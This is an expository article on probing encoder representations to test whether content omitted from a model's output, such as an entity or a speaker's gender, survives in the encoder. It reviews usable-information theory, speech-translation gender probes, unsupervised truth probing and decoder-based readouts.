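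People who prefer simple probes usually already care about how easily information can be extracted. If a linear probe can find Turkey, the information is in a form that later parts of the network could easily use. Sutter and colleagues studied maps that match a network's internal vectors to the steps of a simple algorithm. They tested each map by swapping parts of the vectors between inputs and checking that the output changed as the algorithm implies. Sufficiently flexible non-linear maps got a perfect score even on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. These maps do more than a probe does, but in both cases success with an unrestricted tool reveals little about the network.

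Hewitt and Liang control for a probe's abilities by changing the labels, and Pimentel and colleagues do so by changing the vectors. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) show in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that the two approaches are equivalent as long as the control is random, so the two groups disagree less than they appear to.

For omissions, how strong the probe should be depends on the claim. A strong probe is better for showing that some trace of Turkey survived in $H$. Showing that the decoder should have been able to find that trace requires a probe whose abilities resemble the decoder's.

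### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what the reader can compute. In its example, an intercepted message in code contains as much Shannon information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation would break the code. In practice, the interceptor can learn almost nothing from it.

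They replace the ideal observer with a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers:

$$\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid H)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[H](Y)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H\to Y)=\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid H)$$

Here $f[H](Y)$ is the probability that a predictor assigns to the correct answer when given $H$, and $\inf$ is the lowest average loss that the family can reach or approach. The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the predictor receives no vector. The usable information is the number of bits by which access to $H$ reduces this lowest loss. If the family contains every possible function, the usable information equals the mutual information.

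Usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, since decoding the message raises it from almost nothing to a great deal. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is no contradiction because the computation creates no new information and only makes what was there easier to use. An encoder can likewise make Turkey easier or harder to find than it was in the raw tokens. "The encoder lost Turkey" could therefore be true, as long as we specify the reader.

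A two-bit code shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose $H$ contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and the graph contains Turkey exactly when $a$ and $b$ differ (the XOR function). All four combinations are equally common.

| $a$ | $b$ | Turkey in the graph | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 0 |

The two numbers together determine the answer, so the mutual information is one bit. A linear reader computes the probability of Turkey as $\sigma(w_1a+w_2b+c)$. If both weights are positive, this probability is highest when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, where the right answer is no, and other combinations of signs cause similar errors. The best setting is $w_1=w_2=c=0$, because the loss is convex and its slope there is zero in every direction. This setting gives 50% every time, so the loss is one bit with or without $H$,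 and the usable information is zero.

A two-layer reader can compute

$$s=g(a+b)-2\,g(a+b-1)$$

where $g$ again sets negative numbers to zero. The last column of the table shows that $s$ is 1 exactly when Turkey is in the graph. With an output of $\sigma(k(s-\tfrac12))$, the loss approaches zero as $k$ grows, so the usable information is the full bit. If another encoder layer computed $s$, a linear reader could get the full bit from that layer, although the layer would have added nothing in Shannon's sense.

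The linear reader has zero usable information when information is measured in bits, but its accuracy can still be above chance. A linear rule that predicts Turkey whenever at least one of the numbers is 1 gets three of the four cases right, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. A study that reports only accuracy could therefore find a signal even though the usable information for a linear reader is zero.

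### What the vectors add to a baseline

Studies often measure what a representation adds by subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's, as Seo and colleagues did with sBERT. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this difference can be negative even when the representation adds information. For example, word identity is a good baseline for predicting part of speech, because most words have only one common part of speech. A representation that resolved only the ambiguous words would score lower than this baseline, even though it adds exactly what the baseline lacks.

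In their method, both probes see the baseline $B$. One probe gets $B$ and the representation side by side, and the other gets $B$ and a row of zeros:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;H])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf 0])$$

If performance is the negative of the loss, this difference estimates conditional usable information:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H\to Y\mid B)=\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,H)$$

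If $a$ is the baseline and $b$ is the representation in the XOR code, and the readers have two layers, subtracting one score from the other gives zero because neither $a$ nor $b$ is useful alone, while the conditional method gives the full bit.

The difference also matters in real models. Hewitt and colleagues probed RoBERTa, a text encoder similar to BERT, for parts of speech. The information seemed to fade in the later layers when measured by subtraction. The conditional method showed that only the part already available from the word vectors faded, while the part that came from context lasted much deeper into the network. The two methods gave the same trends for named entities and sentiment.

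Conditioning on a baseline would help with redundant entities such as Turkey, which a content probe might predict only because it detects Istanbul. If the baseline is a list of the graph's other entities, the conditional score measures what $H$ adds about Turkey beyond what those entities imply. The data would have to include graphs that name Istanbul without naming Turkey. Otherwise Istanbul would always imply Turkey, and $H$ could add nothing. For a failure probe, the baseline could be the twelve input features from Faille and colleagues' regression.

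### The decoder as a reader

The decoder also reads $H$, but while a researcher trains a probe specifically to find Turkey, the decoder was trained to write whole texts, and its weights are fixed by the time anyone looks for an omission. It may therefore fail to extract something that another decoder of the same design, with different weights, could.

A probe can also find information that is invisible to the decoder. In BART, $H$ enters the decoder only as the keys $HW_K$ and the values $HW_V$. Suppose that the encoder marks Turkey along a direction $u$, and that in every cross-attention layer

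$$uW_K=uW_V=0$$

Moving the vectors in $H$ along $u$ then has no effect on the text, though a linear probe could detect the mark perfectly. Trained matrices probably don't erase any direction exactly, but they can shrink one until it has almost no effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly warns that a probe can pick up information left over from earlier processing that later computation never accesses.

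The opposite can also happen. In this example, the encoder outputs two vectors of three numbers each, and only the signs of the third numbers distinguish a graph with Turkey from one with Norway.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| Norway | (1, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 1) | (½, ½, 0) |

The averages are identical, so no probe that uses only the average can distinguish the countries. Cross-attention can distinguish them by putting nearly all its weight on one token. If a query's dot products with the two keys are 10 and 0, token 1 gets more than 99.99% of the weight, and a value matrix that copies the third number then produces almost exactly 1 for Turkey and −1 for Norway. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a real encoder, but partial cancellation would weaken the signal in the average.

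The decoder, too, can read information nonlinearly. Its feed-forward layers could compute an XOR, for example, if training had given them suitable weights. Some researchers have used a decoder as the probe, which is the most direct way to find out what a decoder can extract.

### What a content probe's result supports

Suppose a content probe distinguishes graphs containing Turkey from similar graphs containing Greece or Norway when the text omits the country. If its loss on new cases is 0.3 bits out of one, $H$ contained at least 0.7 bits about the country in those cases, give or take sampling error, so the encoder can't have erased the country from most of them. This result wouldn't be very surprising, since probes of decoder-only models also find information in the internal vectors that doesn't show in the next-token predictions, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes.

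Saying that the decoder could have used the information is a further claim. A linear probe on averaged vectors supports it best, because cross-attention with equal weights on every token also computes an average, and a value matrix can apply the probe's weights to that average. A decoder of the same design could therefore extract whatever the probe did, though the trained decoder may not. A deep probe gives less support, because it may rely on a computation that the decoder lacks the capacity to perform.

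A negative result shows much less, only that this kind of classifier, with this much training, couldn't extract the country. If the probe's loss is one bit, the lower bound on the mutual information is zero, which is compatible with any amount of information in $H$. The probe may have had too few examples or been too simple, as in the gender-bias experiment in *Is Probing All You Need?*, or the averaging may have hidden the signal.

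Negative results are more informative in comparisons, such as the one between omitted and mentioned entities that Faille and colleagues didn't report. If the probe does worse on the omitted cases, $H$ has less usable information about them for that kind of probe. Both groups would need the same proportion of graphs with and without Turkey, because that proportion determines how many bits the probe can gain. If a newly trained decoder and a probe with its own attention layer also did worse on the omitted cases, it would be reasonable to say that the encoder had made the country too hard to extract, even if $H$ still contained it in Shannon's sense.

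## Cases where the encoder holds what the output lacks

Faille and colleagues didn't report how well their content probe did on the entities that BART omitted, but speech translation offers a close equivalent of that comparison. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) tests systems that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. The English words "I was born" don't indicate the speaker's gender, but French needs "né" for a man and "née" for a woman, so the only clue is the voice. If a system writes "né" for a woman, it has distorted part of its input, and a probe can check whether the encoder had kept the information that the decoder needed.

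### Speaker gender in speech translation

Fucci and colleagues' probe extracts information in nearly the same way as a decoder. It uses the cross-attention formula with its own learned matrices, but a single learned query replaces the decoder's queries. A linear layer then turns the result into a probability for each gender. If this probe succeeds, a decoder with suitable weights could get the same information with one attention head.

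They trained it on 5,061 clips, half of them by women, and no speaker appeared in both the training and test data. The labels came from the pronouns speakers declared for themselves, and the study covers only "she" and "he".

The attention layer made a large difference for one encoder. On general test recordings, the attention probe had an F1 of 89.60 on ZeroSwot's speech encoder, while a linear probe on averaged vectors had 76.44. On an ordinary encoder-decoder, the two probes were close, at 92.21 and 90.10. The attention weights were mostly highest near the start of a recording, and averaging over the whole recording dilutes information concentrated there. The attention probe also has many more trainable parameters, so averaging may not account for the whole gap.

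Fucci and colleagues compared three systems. One is the ordinary encoder-decoder, trained for speech translation. The other two, ZeroSwot and SeamlessM4T, connect a pretrained speech encoder to a text translation model through an adapter, a small network that shortens the sequence of speech vectors and converts it to the format the translation model expects. The table gives averages over the three languages, for sentences in which only the voice determines the right form. A probe guessing at random would have an F1 of about 50.

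| | Probe F1 before the adapter | Probe F1 on the final speech vectors | Feminine forms correct | Masculine forms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | (no adapter) | 94.64 | 78.53% | 92.25% |
| ZeroSwot | 89.61 | 61.36 | 50.69% | 74.90% |
| SeamlessM4T | 68.47 | 53.95 | 14.33% | 90.25% |

The article's text gives 87.62% for the encoder-decoder's masculine forms, but the results for the three languages average 92.25%. The accuracies include only the words that a system produced in one gender or the other, which for the encoder-decoder were about 58% of the relevant words. When Fucci and colleagues checked the excluded Italian outputs by hand and added the ones they could judge, no accuracy changed by more than three points.

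In the encoder-decoder, the probe correctly classifies 99% of the women's recordings and between 87% and 94% of the men's, depending on the language. The translations, however, are worse for women, with more than a fifth of the feminine forms wrong. If the decoder wrote masculine forms because the encoder output contained only weak evidence that the speaker was a woman, the probe should have had trouble with women too.

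Fucci and colleagues also compared the probe's prediction with the system's translation case by case. In 33 Spanish, 33 French and 38 Italian translations, the probe correctly identified the speaker as a woman but the system wrote a masculine form. The reverse, a feminine form for a man whom the probe had correctly identified, happened 4, 4 and 2 times. So in 104 cases where the translation got a woman's gender wrong, the encoder output contained her gender in a form that attention can extract.

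A few of these translations switch the speaker's gender within a sentence. One speaker describes herself as a citizen and a bridge builder, and the Spanish output translates "citizen" as the feminine "ciudadana" but "builder" as the masculine "constructor". In an Italian output, the speaker is a "ricercatrice" (a female researcher) and, one word later, a "professore", which is masculine. Both nouns in each sentence came from the same encoder output. The decoder evidently used the speaker's gender for the first noun, and when it generated the second, it also had the feminine form of the first in its own preceding text.

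This is much better evidence against a loss in the encoder than anything in the study of BART. However, the encoder may have kept the right information and also added something misleading. Self-attention may have given the vectors for "professor" a masculine association from the encoder's training data, and the decoder may have followed that association instead of the voice. Interventions on a different speech model give this possibility some support, because they suggest that its encoder contributes expectations about which words are likely.

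It is also debatable whether the translation should depend on the voice at all. Fucci and colleagues don't recommend it, since a voice can be a poor guide to someone's gender identity. They use gender because the target language's grammar requires the decoder to mark it, which makes failures easy to count.

### Content that becomes unreadable at the adapter

In ZeroSwot, the content probe's average F1 falls from 89.61 before the adapter to 61.36 after it, so gender is much harder to extract from the adapter's output. In SeamlessM4T, the average F1 starts lower and also falls across the adapter, from 68.47 to 53.95.

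A likely reason is ZeroSwot's training, which pulled the adapted speech vectors towards the vectors that a translation model computes from written text. A written "I was born" contains nothing about the speaker's voice, so an adapter that matched the text vectors perfectly would have to discard information about the voice. That needn't lower overall translation quality. ZeroSwot scored highest of the three on COMET, an automatic quality score, with 83.94, and the encoder-decoder scored lowest, with 74.77.

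A weak probe result after the adapter shows that usable information was lost, though some trace of the voice may survive in a form that neither the probe nor the decoder can extract. The translations also suggest such a loss. The probe does little better than guessing on SeamlessM4T's final speech vectors, and SeamlessM4T gets 90% of the masculine forms right and 14% of the feminine ones. We would expect roughly this from a decoder that gets no information about gender and usually writes the masculine. The probe does slightly better on ZeroSwot's final speech vectors, and ZeroSwot gets about half of the feminine forms right.

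Across the three systems, the probe's score and the accuracy of the gendered words rise together. Fucci and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.99, so a straight line explains nearly all of the variation. The nine results, one for each model and language, lie close together within each model. Averaging over languages leaves three points, and their $R^2$ is still 0.99, but three unrelated pairs of numbers would line up this well about 7% of the time. The lower end of the line is also nearly guaranteed because half of the speakers are women. A system that always writes the masculine gets about 50% of the words right, and a probe that finds nothing also has an F1 of about 50. The 104 mismatched translations are better evidence about where individual errors come from.

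### Content that nobody asked for

A transcript of an English recording isn't expected to include the speaker's gender, so a recogniser that leaves it out has not made an error. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) found a good deal of this kind of information in the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, by training linear probes on each layer's vectors, averaged over time.

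| Property | Best layer (of 32) | Accuracy at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 25 | 94.6% |
| Clean or difficult recording | 27 | 90.0% |
| Accent (four groups) | 22 | 97.0% |

These results show that the encoder of a model trained to transcribe can retain information irrelevant to the transcript. They aren't evidence of a fault in Whisper's decoder, since transcription doesn't require that information.

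Glazer and colleagues compare the probe with one model that has to state the content. Qwen2-Audio combines the same Whisper encoder, with its weights frozen, and a large language model that can answer questions about a recording. It gave the speaker's gender correctly 87.8% of the time when asked, compared with 94.6% for the probe. They conclude that the model encodes more information than its output shows.

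The 6.8-point gap is weak evidence for that conclusion. The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and tested on recordings from the same collection, while Qwen2-Audio was only prompted with the question. Part of the probe's advantage may therefore come from training on this kind of recording. Fine-tuning Qwen2-Audio on the same 2,000 examples would make the comparison fairer.

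The probe's figure also comes from layer 25, which gave the best test accuracy, while the language model receives the output of the top layer. The choice of layer can matter, since accuracy in the layer-by-layer results for accents falls from 82.5% at layer 25 to 78.5% at layer 31. Those results also make the 97.0% at layer 22 look doubtful, because accuracy would have to rise 18 points from 79.0% at layer 20 and then fall nearly 15 points by layer 25.

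### Numbers in summarisation encoders

Some encoders make content harder to extract. Researchers trained probes to recover numbers from the encoder outputs of eight models fine-tuned to write summaries, which sometimes contain figures that are not in the source text. In one task, the probe had to recover a percentage between 0 and 99.9. Its root-mean-square error was 11.7 points for a version of T5 and 11.3 for a version of Pegasus, another summarisation model. The error was 9.4 with random vectors in place of an encoder's.

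If the percentages were spread evenly over the range, always guessing the middle would give an error of about 29. The random vectors did better, so they must have preserved some of the number's identity. By the same standard, the T5 encoder had kept a fair amount of information about the percentage, though in a less convenient form.

The model's design can't be the whole explanation, because two versions of BART fine-tuned on different collections of news articles had errors of 5.3 and 9.4. A trained BERT not fine-tuned for summaries had an error of 5.6, so fine-tuning may sometimes make numbers harder to extract. To find out whether this leads to wrong figures in the summaries, one would have to score the probe separately on the numbers that each summary got right and wrong, as Fucci and colleagues did for gender.

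### Truth values found without labels

All of these probes learned from labelled examples, which leaves room for the objection that the probe acquired its skill from the labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a yes-or-no question and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It subtracts the average vector of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

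$$L=\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises the probe for giving both texts a probability of one half. The formula does not include the right answers, which Burns and colleagues use only at the end, to decide which of the probe's two outputs means "yes".

For encoder-decoder models, they tried the top layer of the encoder and the top layer of the decoder, and kept the one with the lower loss. They kept the encoder layer for T5 and for UnifiedQA, a model tuned to answer questions, and the decoder layer for T0. The table gives average accuracies over ten datasets.

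| | T5 (encoder) | UnifiedQA (encoder) | T0 (decoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, calibrated | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 |
| CCS | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 |

T0 was trained on nine of the ten datasets, so its answers are unusually good. For T5, a probe trained with labels beats the model's answers by almost 26 points. The gap is much smaller for UnifiedQA, which suggests that T5's gap is partly due to difficulty answering questions in this format.

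In the most relevant experiment, Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before the real one to push the model toward continuing the pattern. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its encoder rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes from one model.

This comparison is also less direct than the one for speaker gender. To test a proposed answer with the probe, the answer had to be included in the encoder's input. When UnifiedQA generates its own answer, the encoder's input contains only the question. The probe and the decoder therefore worked from different encoder outputs. A decoder may fail to produce an answer that a probe would classify as correct if the encoder were given it.

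Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the formula doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and let the probe output $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$. Then

$$L=\left[h-(1-(1-h))\right]^2+\min(h,1-h)^2=0$$

because $h$ is either 0 or 1. Every such property gives a perfect score, so which one the probe finds depends on what is most prominent in the vectors.

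Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many probes had learned to distinguish the two words perfectly. In another experiment, the probes learned the opinion of a fictional reviewer called Alice. The main results come from Chinchilla, a decoder-only model, but the paper reports similar patterns for the encoder output of T5. The distractions had less effect on an instruction-tuned T5, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the effect was clear.

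Later work has added to these doubts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, their wording, and then assumes that the next most prominent is knowledge. The research group EleutherAI found that how well CCS worked varied a lot between runs, datasets and models.

The criticism applies to what an unlabelled search will find in a new setting. It doesn't invalidate the accuracies that Burns and colleagues measured against known answers, including the 83.8% under misleading prompts. It also doesn't show that the distracted models had lost the review's sentiment, since reviews in Chinchilla's vectors still formed visible groups by sentiment within the larger groups for "Banana" and "Shed". Labels remain the more reliable way to find a particular property, as long as the researcher checks what else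 the probe could have learned from them.

### Decoder-only models

Researchers have found similar gaps in models without a separate encoder. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested eight models on 80 questions whose premises contradict common sense, for example by describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe on ordinary questions and applied it to these. The probe recovered the answer that the premises support with at least 96.9% accuracy in each model, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time.

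The format of the question had a large effect on what the models could express. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.988 when it had to choose between two causal directions labelled A and B, but 0.263 on the plain yes-or-no question. This is evidence, without relying on a probe, that the model could give the right answer but usually didn't in the yes-or-no format.

Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their labels were partly confounded with question format, so some of the probe's success may come from wording. The probe also passed stricter tests with matched wording, but the 14-billion-parameter model's output answers were right on those items too. For that model, the best-controlled questions therefore show no gap between the probe and the output. Moving the internal vectors along the probe's direction also had almost no effect on the output answers, changing their accuracy by at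 most 0.025.

In *What do your logits know?*, three models that accept images answered whether a photograph contained a given object. A probe on Qwen3-VL's internal vectors could tell with a balanced accuracy of 0.94 whether the photograph also showed a person, which the question did not ask about. A probe given only the scores for "yes" and "no" did no better than chance. A one-word answer about a bicycle, for example, should not mention a person, so the output appropriately omitted unasked content rather than failing to state something it should have.

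Hidden factual knowledge is closer to a real failure. *What do your logits know?* cites work by Orgad and colleagues, who recovered correct answers from the internal vectors of models that had hallucinated, and by Halawi and colleagues, who found that some layers can contain the true answer when the output is false. But such facts usually come from training rather than the prompt. A model that has learned the capital of Turkey but names the wrong city has failed to recall a fact, whereas BART had "Turkey" in its input and only needed to include it in the output. A decoder-only model also uses the same stack of layers for reading and writing, so a gap between its internal vectors and its answer can show that later steps didn't use the content, but can't separate an encoder's errors from a decoder's.

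## Using a decoder to read the encoder

A researcher can also pass the encoder's vectors to a decoder and look at the text it generates. The decoder can be the model's own or a new one that the researcher trains on the same encoder. The text shows whether the decoder names Turkey, misspells it or names another country, which is useful because a content probe gives only a probability that Turkey is in the graph.

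### Stopping the encoder early

DecoderLens, the method that Langedijk and colleagues introduced, uses the model's own decoder and needs no training. It stops the encoder after layer $i$, applies the rescaling step $f$ that normally follows the top layer, and lets the decoder write from the result:

$$\mathrm{DecoderLens}(\mathbf{w},i)=Dec\left(f(Enc(\mathbf{w})_i)\right)$$

When $i$ is the top layer, this is the ordinary model. The texts from lower layers show roughly at which layer a word becomes available to the decoder, and whether it stays available.

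Langedijk and colleagues asked three sizes of Flan-T5, a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions, for the capitals of 193 countries. With normally capitalised prompts, all three models did better when the decoder used some intermediate encoder layer than when it used the top one. For Colombia, the decoder of the three-billion-parameter model produced "The capital of Colombia is Bogotá." from layer 12 of 24, "Buenos Aires" from layer 19, "colombia" from layer 21 and "bogota" from the top layer. With lower-case prompts, the top layer was always best. The tokeniser splits 188 of the lower-case country names into several tokens, compared with 87 of the capitalised ones, so the encoder may need more layers to combine them.

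The result for capitalised prompts is weaker than it looks, because the best of two dozen layers will often beat the top layer partly by luck. Also, the input doesn't include the capital city, Bogotá, so the encoder could have passed on only the country's name, and the decoder could have supplied the city from what it learned in training.

A second experiment avoids the problem of recalled facts. Langedijk and colleagues trained a small transformer, with six encoder layers, to find true-or-false values for variables that make a logical formula true. In 2.6% of cases, the decoder answered correctly when given the output of layer five but incorrectly when given the output of layer six. In about a fifth of those cases, the layer-six answer left out a necessary variable, which is an omission in the strict sense. The decoder was the same both times, so the sixth encoder layer must have caused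 the change.

These cases are rare, but they seem to be a side effect of something the encoder does often. A correct answer may leave out variables whose values don't matter, and at least in this small model, the last two encoder layers help to remove them. About 20% of the answers from layers five and six were the previous layer's answer with one or more variables taken out.

In *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in speech by applying DecoderLens to Whisper-large-v2 in seven low-resource languages. They chose the layer on one set of recordings and tested it on another, which avoids picking the best layer after seeing the test results. In five of the seven languages, the decoder got fewer characters wrong when it read an earlier layer instead of the top one, although in two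 of those five the error rate fell by less than two percentage points. For Javanese, the character error rate fell from 41.3% at the top layer (layer 32) to 36.1% at layer 29. The top layer's transcripts contained many more Indonesian words, while those from layer 29 were closer to the sounds of the recording. The last three encoder layers apparently pushed the decoder towards Indonesian, a related language, so part of this distortion began in the encoder.

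### When an intermediate layer gives nothing

Glazer and colleagues used the same method, under the name Encoder Lens, on Whisper-large-v3 and 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. Up to about layer 22 of 32, the decoder mostly wrote nothing or a punctuation mark. Between layers 20 and 27, it sometimes wrote a fluent phrase that began like the recording but then diverged from it. One speaker says "Yes, I need repose" and then describes an agitating day, but when reading layer 26, the decoder wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." Around layer 27 the decoder began to repeat itself, and at layer 30 it repeated itself in about 60% of the samples. Only the last two layers gave fluent, correct transcripts.

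The encoder may identify the words before its last two layers. Whisper's decoder learned to work only with vectors from the top layer, so an earlier layer may represent the same words in a format that the decoder's weights don't fit. Langedijk and colleagues call this problem representational drift. The layer at which text becomes readable also varies between versions of Whisper. In an example from the 24-layer Whisper-medium, most of a sentence about switching off gadgets was readable from layer 15, with "news" in place of "in use" until the last few layers corrected it.

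Qwen2-Audio provides a more direct check because it pairs a different decoder with what should be Whisper's frozen encoder. Its decoder wrote accurate transcripts from each of the last five encoder layers. If the encoders are identical, layers 28 to 30 contain the words in a usable form, and Whisper's own decoder fails to extract them.

Langedijk and colleagues give an example that shows the same thing without a second decoder. They ran DecoderLens on NLLB, a translation model with twelve encoder layers, using an English sentence about a professor called Ehud Ur. The French text decoded from layer 6 calls him "Eud Ur", and the text from layer 7 has his name right. The name is missing from layer 8's text but reappears in layer 9's. Layer 9 is computed only from layer 8's vectors, and the decoder can hardly have guessed such a name, so the name must have been in layer 8's vectors when the decoder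 omitted it.

Text decoded from an intermediate layer isn't always evidence that the layer contains that content. Qwen2-Audio wrote "Kids are talking by the door" from the earlier layers at least once for 390 of the 400 recordings, whatever the language. The decoder in the logic experiment listed variables and values in the correct order even when Langedijk and colleagues gave it random noise. A readout is convincing only if it contains something specific that the decoder would be unlikely to write anyway.

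### Scoring a text the decoder did not write

At the top layer, DecoderLens just repeats the original omission. But a decoder also gives a probability to every token it doesn't write, and forced scoring uses these. The researcher supplies the whole text $y$ and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$\log P(y\mid H)=\sum_{t}\log P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},H)$$

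Suppose BART has written that Atasoy lives in Istanbul. The next token could be a full stop, with a probability of 0.55, or a comma leading to "Turkey", with a probability of 0.40. Greedy decoding picks the full stop, and would produce the same text if the comma had a probability of only 0.001. Forced scoring distinguishes the two cases because it measures the probability of the continuation with "Turkey" even when greedy decoding doesn't choose it.

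Comparing the probability of a text that mentions Turkey with that of one that doesn't is biased against the longer text, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, showed how badly this can distort the scores. They built a search guaranteed to find a translation model's most probable output and ran it on 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of them, the most probable German translation was an empty one. Greedy decoding missed the most probable translation 73.6% of the time, but its translations were much better, with a BLEU score of 29.3 out of 100 against 2.1 for the exact search.

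Dividing the score by the number of tokens brought the translations back to a sensible length, but exact search still did slightly worse than ordinary beam search. The bias toward short outputs varies between tasks. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) found that models that inflect words almost never give the empty string the highest probability. For text generated from graphs, one would have to measure the bias before trusting a comparison between texts of different lengths.

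Contrastive conditioning gets around this by keeping the text fixed and changing the input. Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, used it to find omissions in translations. They deleted a phrase from the source sentence $X$ and checked whether the existing translation $Y$ became more probable:

$$\mathrm{score}(Y\mid X)=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i}\log p(y_i\mid X,y_{<i})$$

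If a German translation leaves out "after landing", it fits the English sentence better once those words are deleted. If deleting a phrase raises the score for how well the two fit, that therefore suggests the translation omits the phrase. A parser chooses which phrases to delete, and the method needs no reference translation.

| | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for omissions, contrastive conditioning | 20.4 | 36.5 |
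| F1 for omissions, classifier trained on artificial errors | 10.6 | 15.9 |
| Flagged phrases that experts judged to be omissions | 36.3% | 13.8% |

Most of the flagged phrases were false alarms, so the method is more useful for finding candidates than for labelling a probe's training data on its own. The scores also came from mBART50, a multilingual translation model, not from the systems that wrote the translations, so they give evidence about the text but not about those systems' encoders.

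To get evidence about the encoder, one can score with the model that made the omission, and reverse the design by fixing a text that does name the country. Let $H$ be the encoder output for the Atasoy graph and $H'$ the output for a copy in which Norway replaces Turkey. The researcher supplies the beginning of a sentence, up to the point where a country would fit, and computes

$$\Delta=\log_2 P(\text{Turkey}\mid \text{prefix},H)-\log_2 P(\text{Turkey}\mid \text{prefix},H')$$

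If the two probabilities are 0.20 and 0.01, $\Delta$ is about 4.3 bits. Length and fluency can't explain the difference, because the text is the same in both cases. Replacing Turkey is better than deleting it, because if the graph didn't give a country, the decoder could still infer it from Istanbul.

However, almost any decoder will give a high probability to some country after the prefix "a city in". A large $\Delta$ shows that the decoder can extract the country from $H$ when given such a prefix, but not that it was likely to generate the prefix itself.

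### A new decoder on a frozen encoder

Forced scoring detects only the information that the original decoder can extract from the encoder's vectors. To test whether another decoder could extract more, a researcher can freeze the encoder and train a new decoder to reproduce the input from those vectors.

The encoder must stay frozen while the new decoder trains. If it can adapt to the new decoder, a successful reconstruction is no evidence about the encoder as it was before. *Neural Machine Translation with Reconstruction* (2016) describes a component that rebuilds the source sentence from the decoder's internal vectors and trains together with the translation model, to make the translation model keep more of the source. When *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) tried this approach, reconstruction soon became so easy that it hardly affected training. The likely danger is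 that the model sets aside part of its vectors for memorising the input.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sub-Layer Functionalities of Transformer Decoder*, kept the translation model frozen. They trained a one-layer decoder to rebuild the source sentence from the vectors in each layer of the model's decoder, and measured success by forced scoring. The source became easier to recover through the lower layers, then harder in the highest ones. Content that reaches the decoder can evidently fade before the output, which may be normal, since the top layers only have to pick the next word. Applying the same procedure to the encoder output as well would show whether an omitted entity becomes hard to recover in the encoder or in the decoder.

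Much of the evidence on how well new decoders work comes from text embeddings, where an encoder compresses a whole passage into a single vector. That makes the task much harder than with BART's $H$, which has a vector for every token. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a decoder on embeddings of 32-token passages from Wikipedia, and it reproduced none of them exactly. They then added a correction step, which runs the first attempt through the encoder, compares the new vector with the target and has a second model revise the text. After 50 rounds of correction, with several candidates kept in each round, the full method, Vec2Text, reproduced 92% of the passages exactly.

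The improvement was just as large for names. On short clinical notes with invented patient names, the plain decoder recovered 10.8% of full names and Vec2Text recovered 89.2%. Someone using only the plain decoder might have concluded that the encoder loses nine names out of ten. Some of the remaining errors look a lot like BART's distortions, such as "Rhona Arntson" becoming "Rhona Arpson".

The method recovers less text with a smaller search. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) allowed five rounds of correction and kept one candidate in each. It recovered 11.1% of short general instructions and 14.8% of health-related ones from GTR-base, the same encoder that Morris and colleagues used for the Wikipedia passages. The texts and training data also differed, so the number of rounds may explain only part of the gap.

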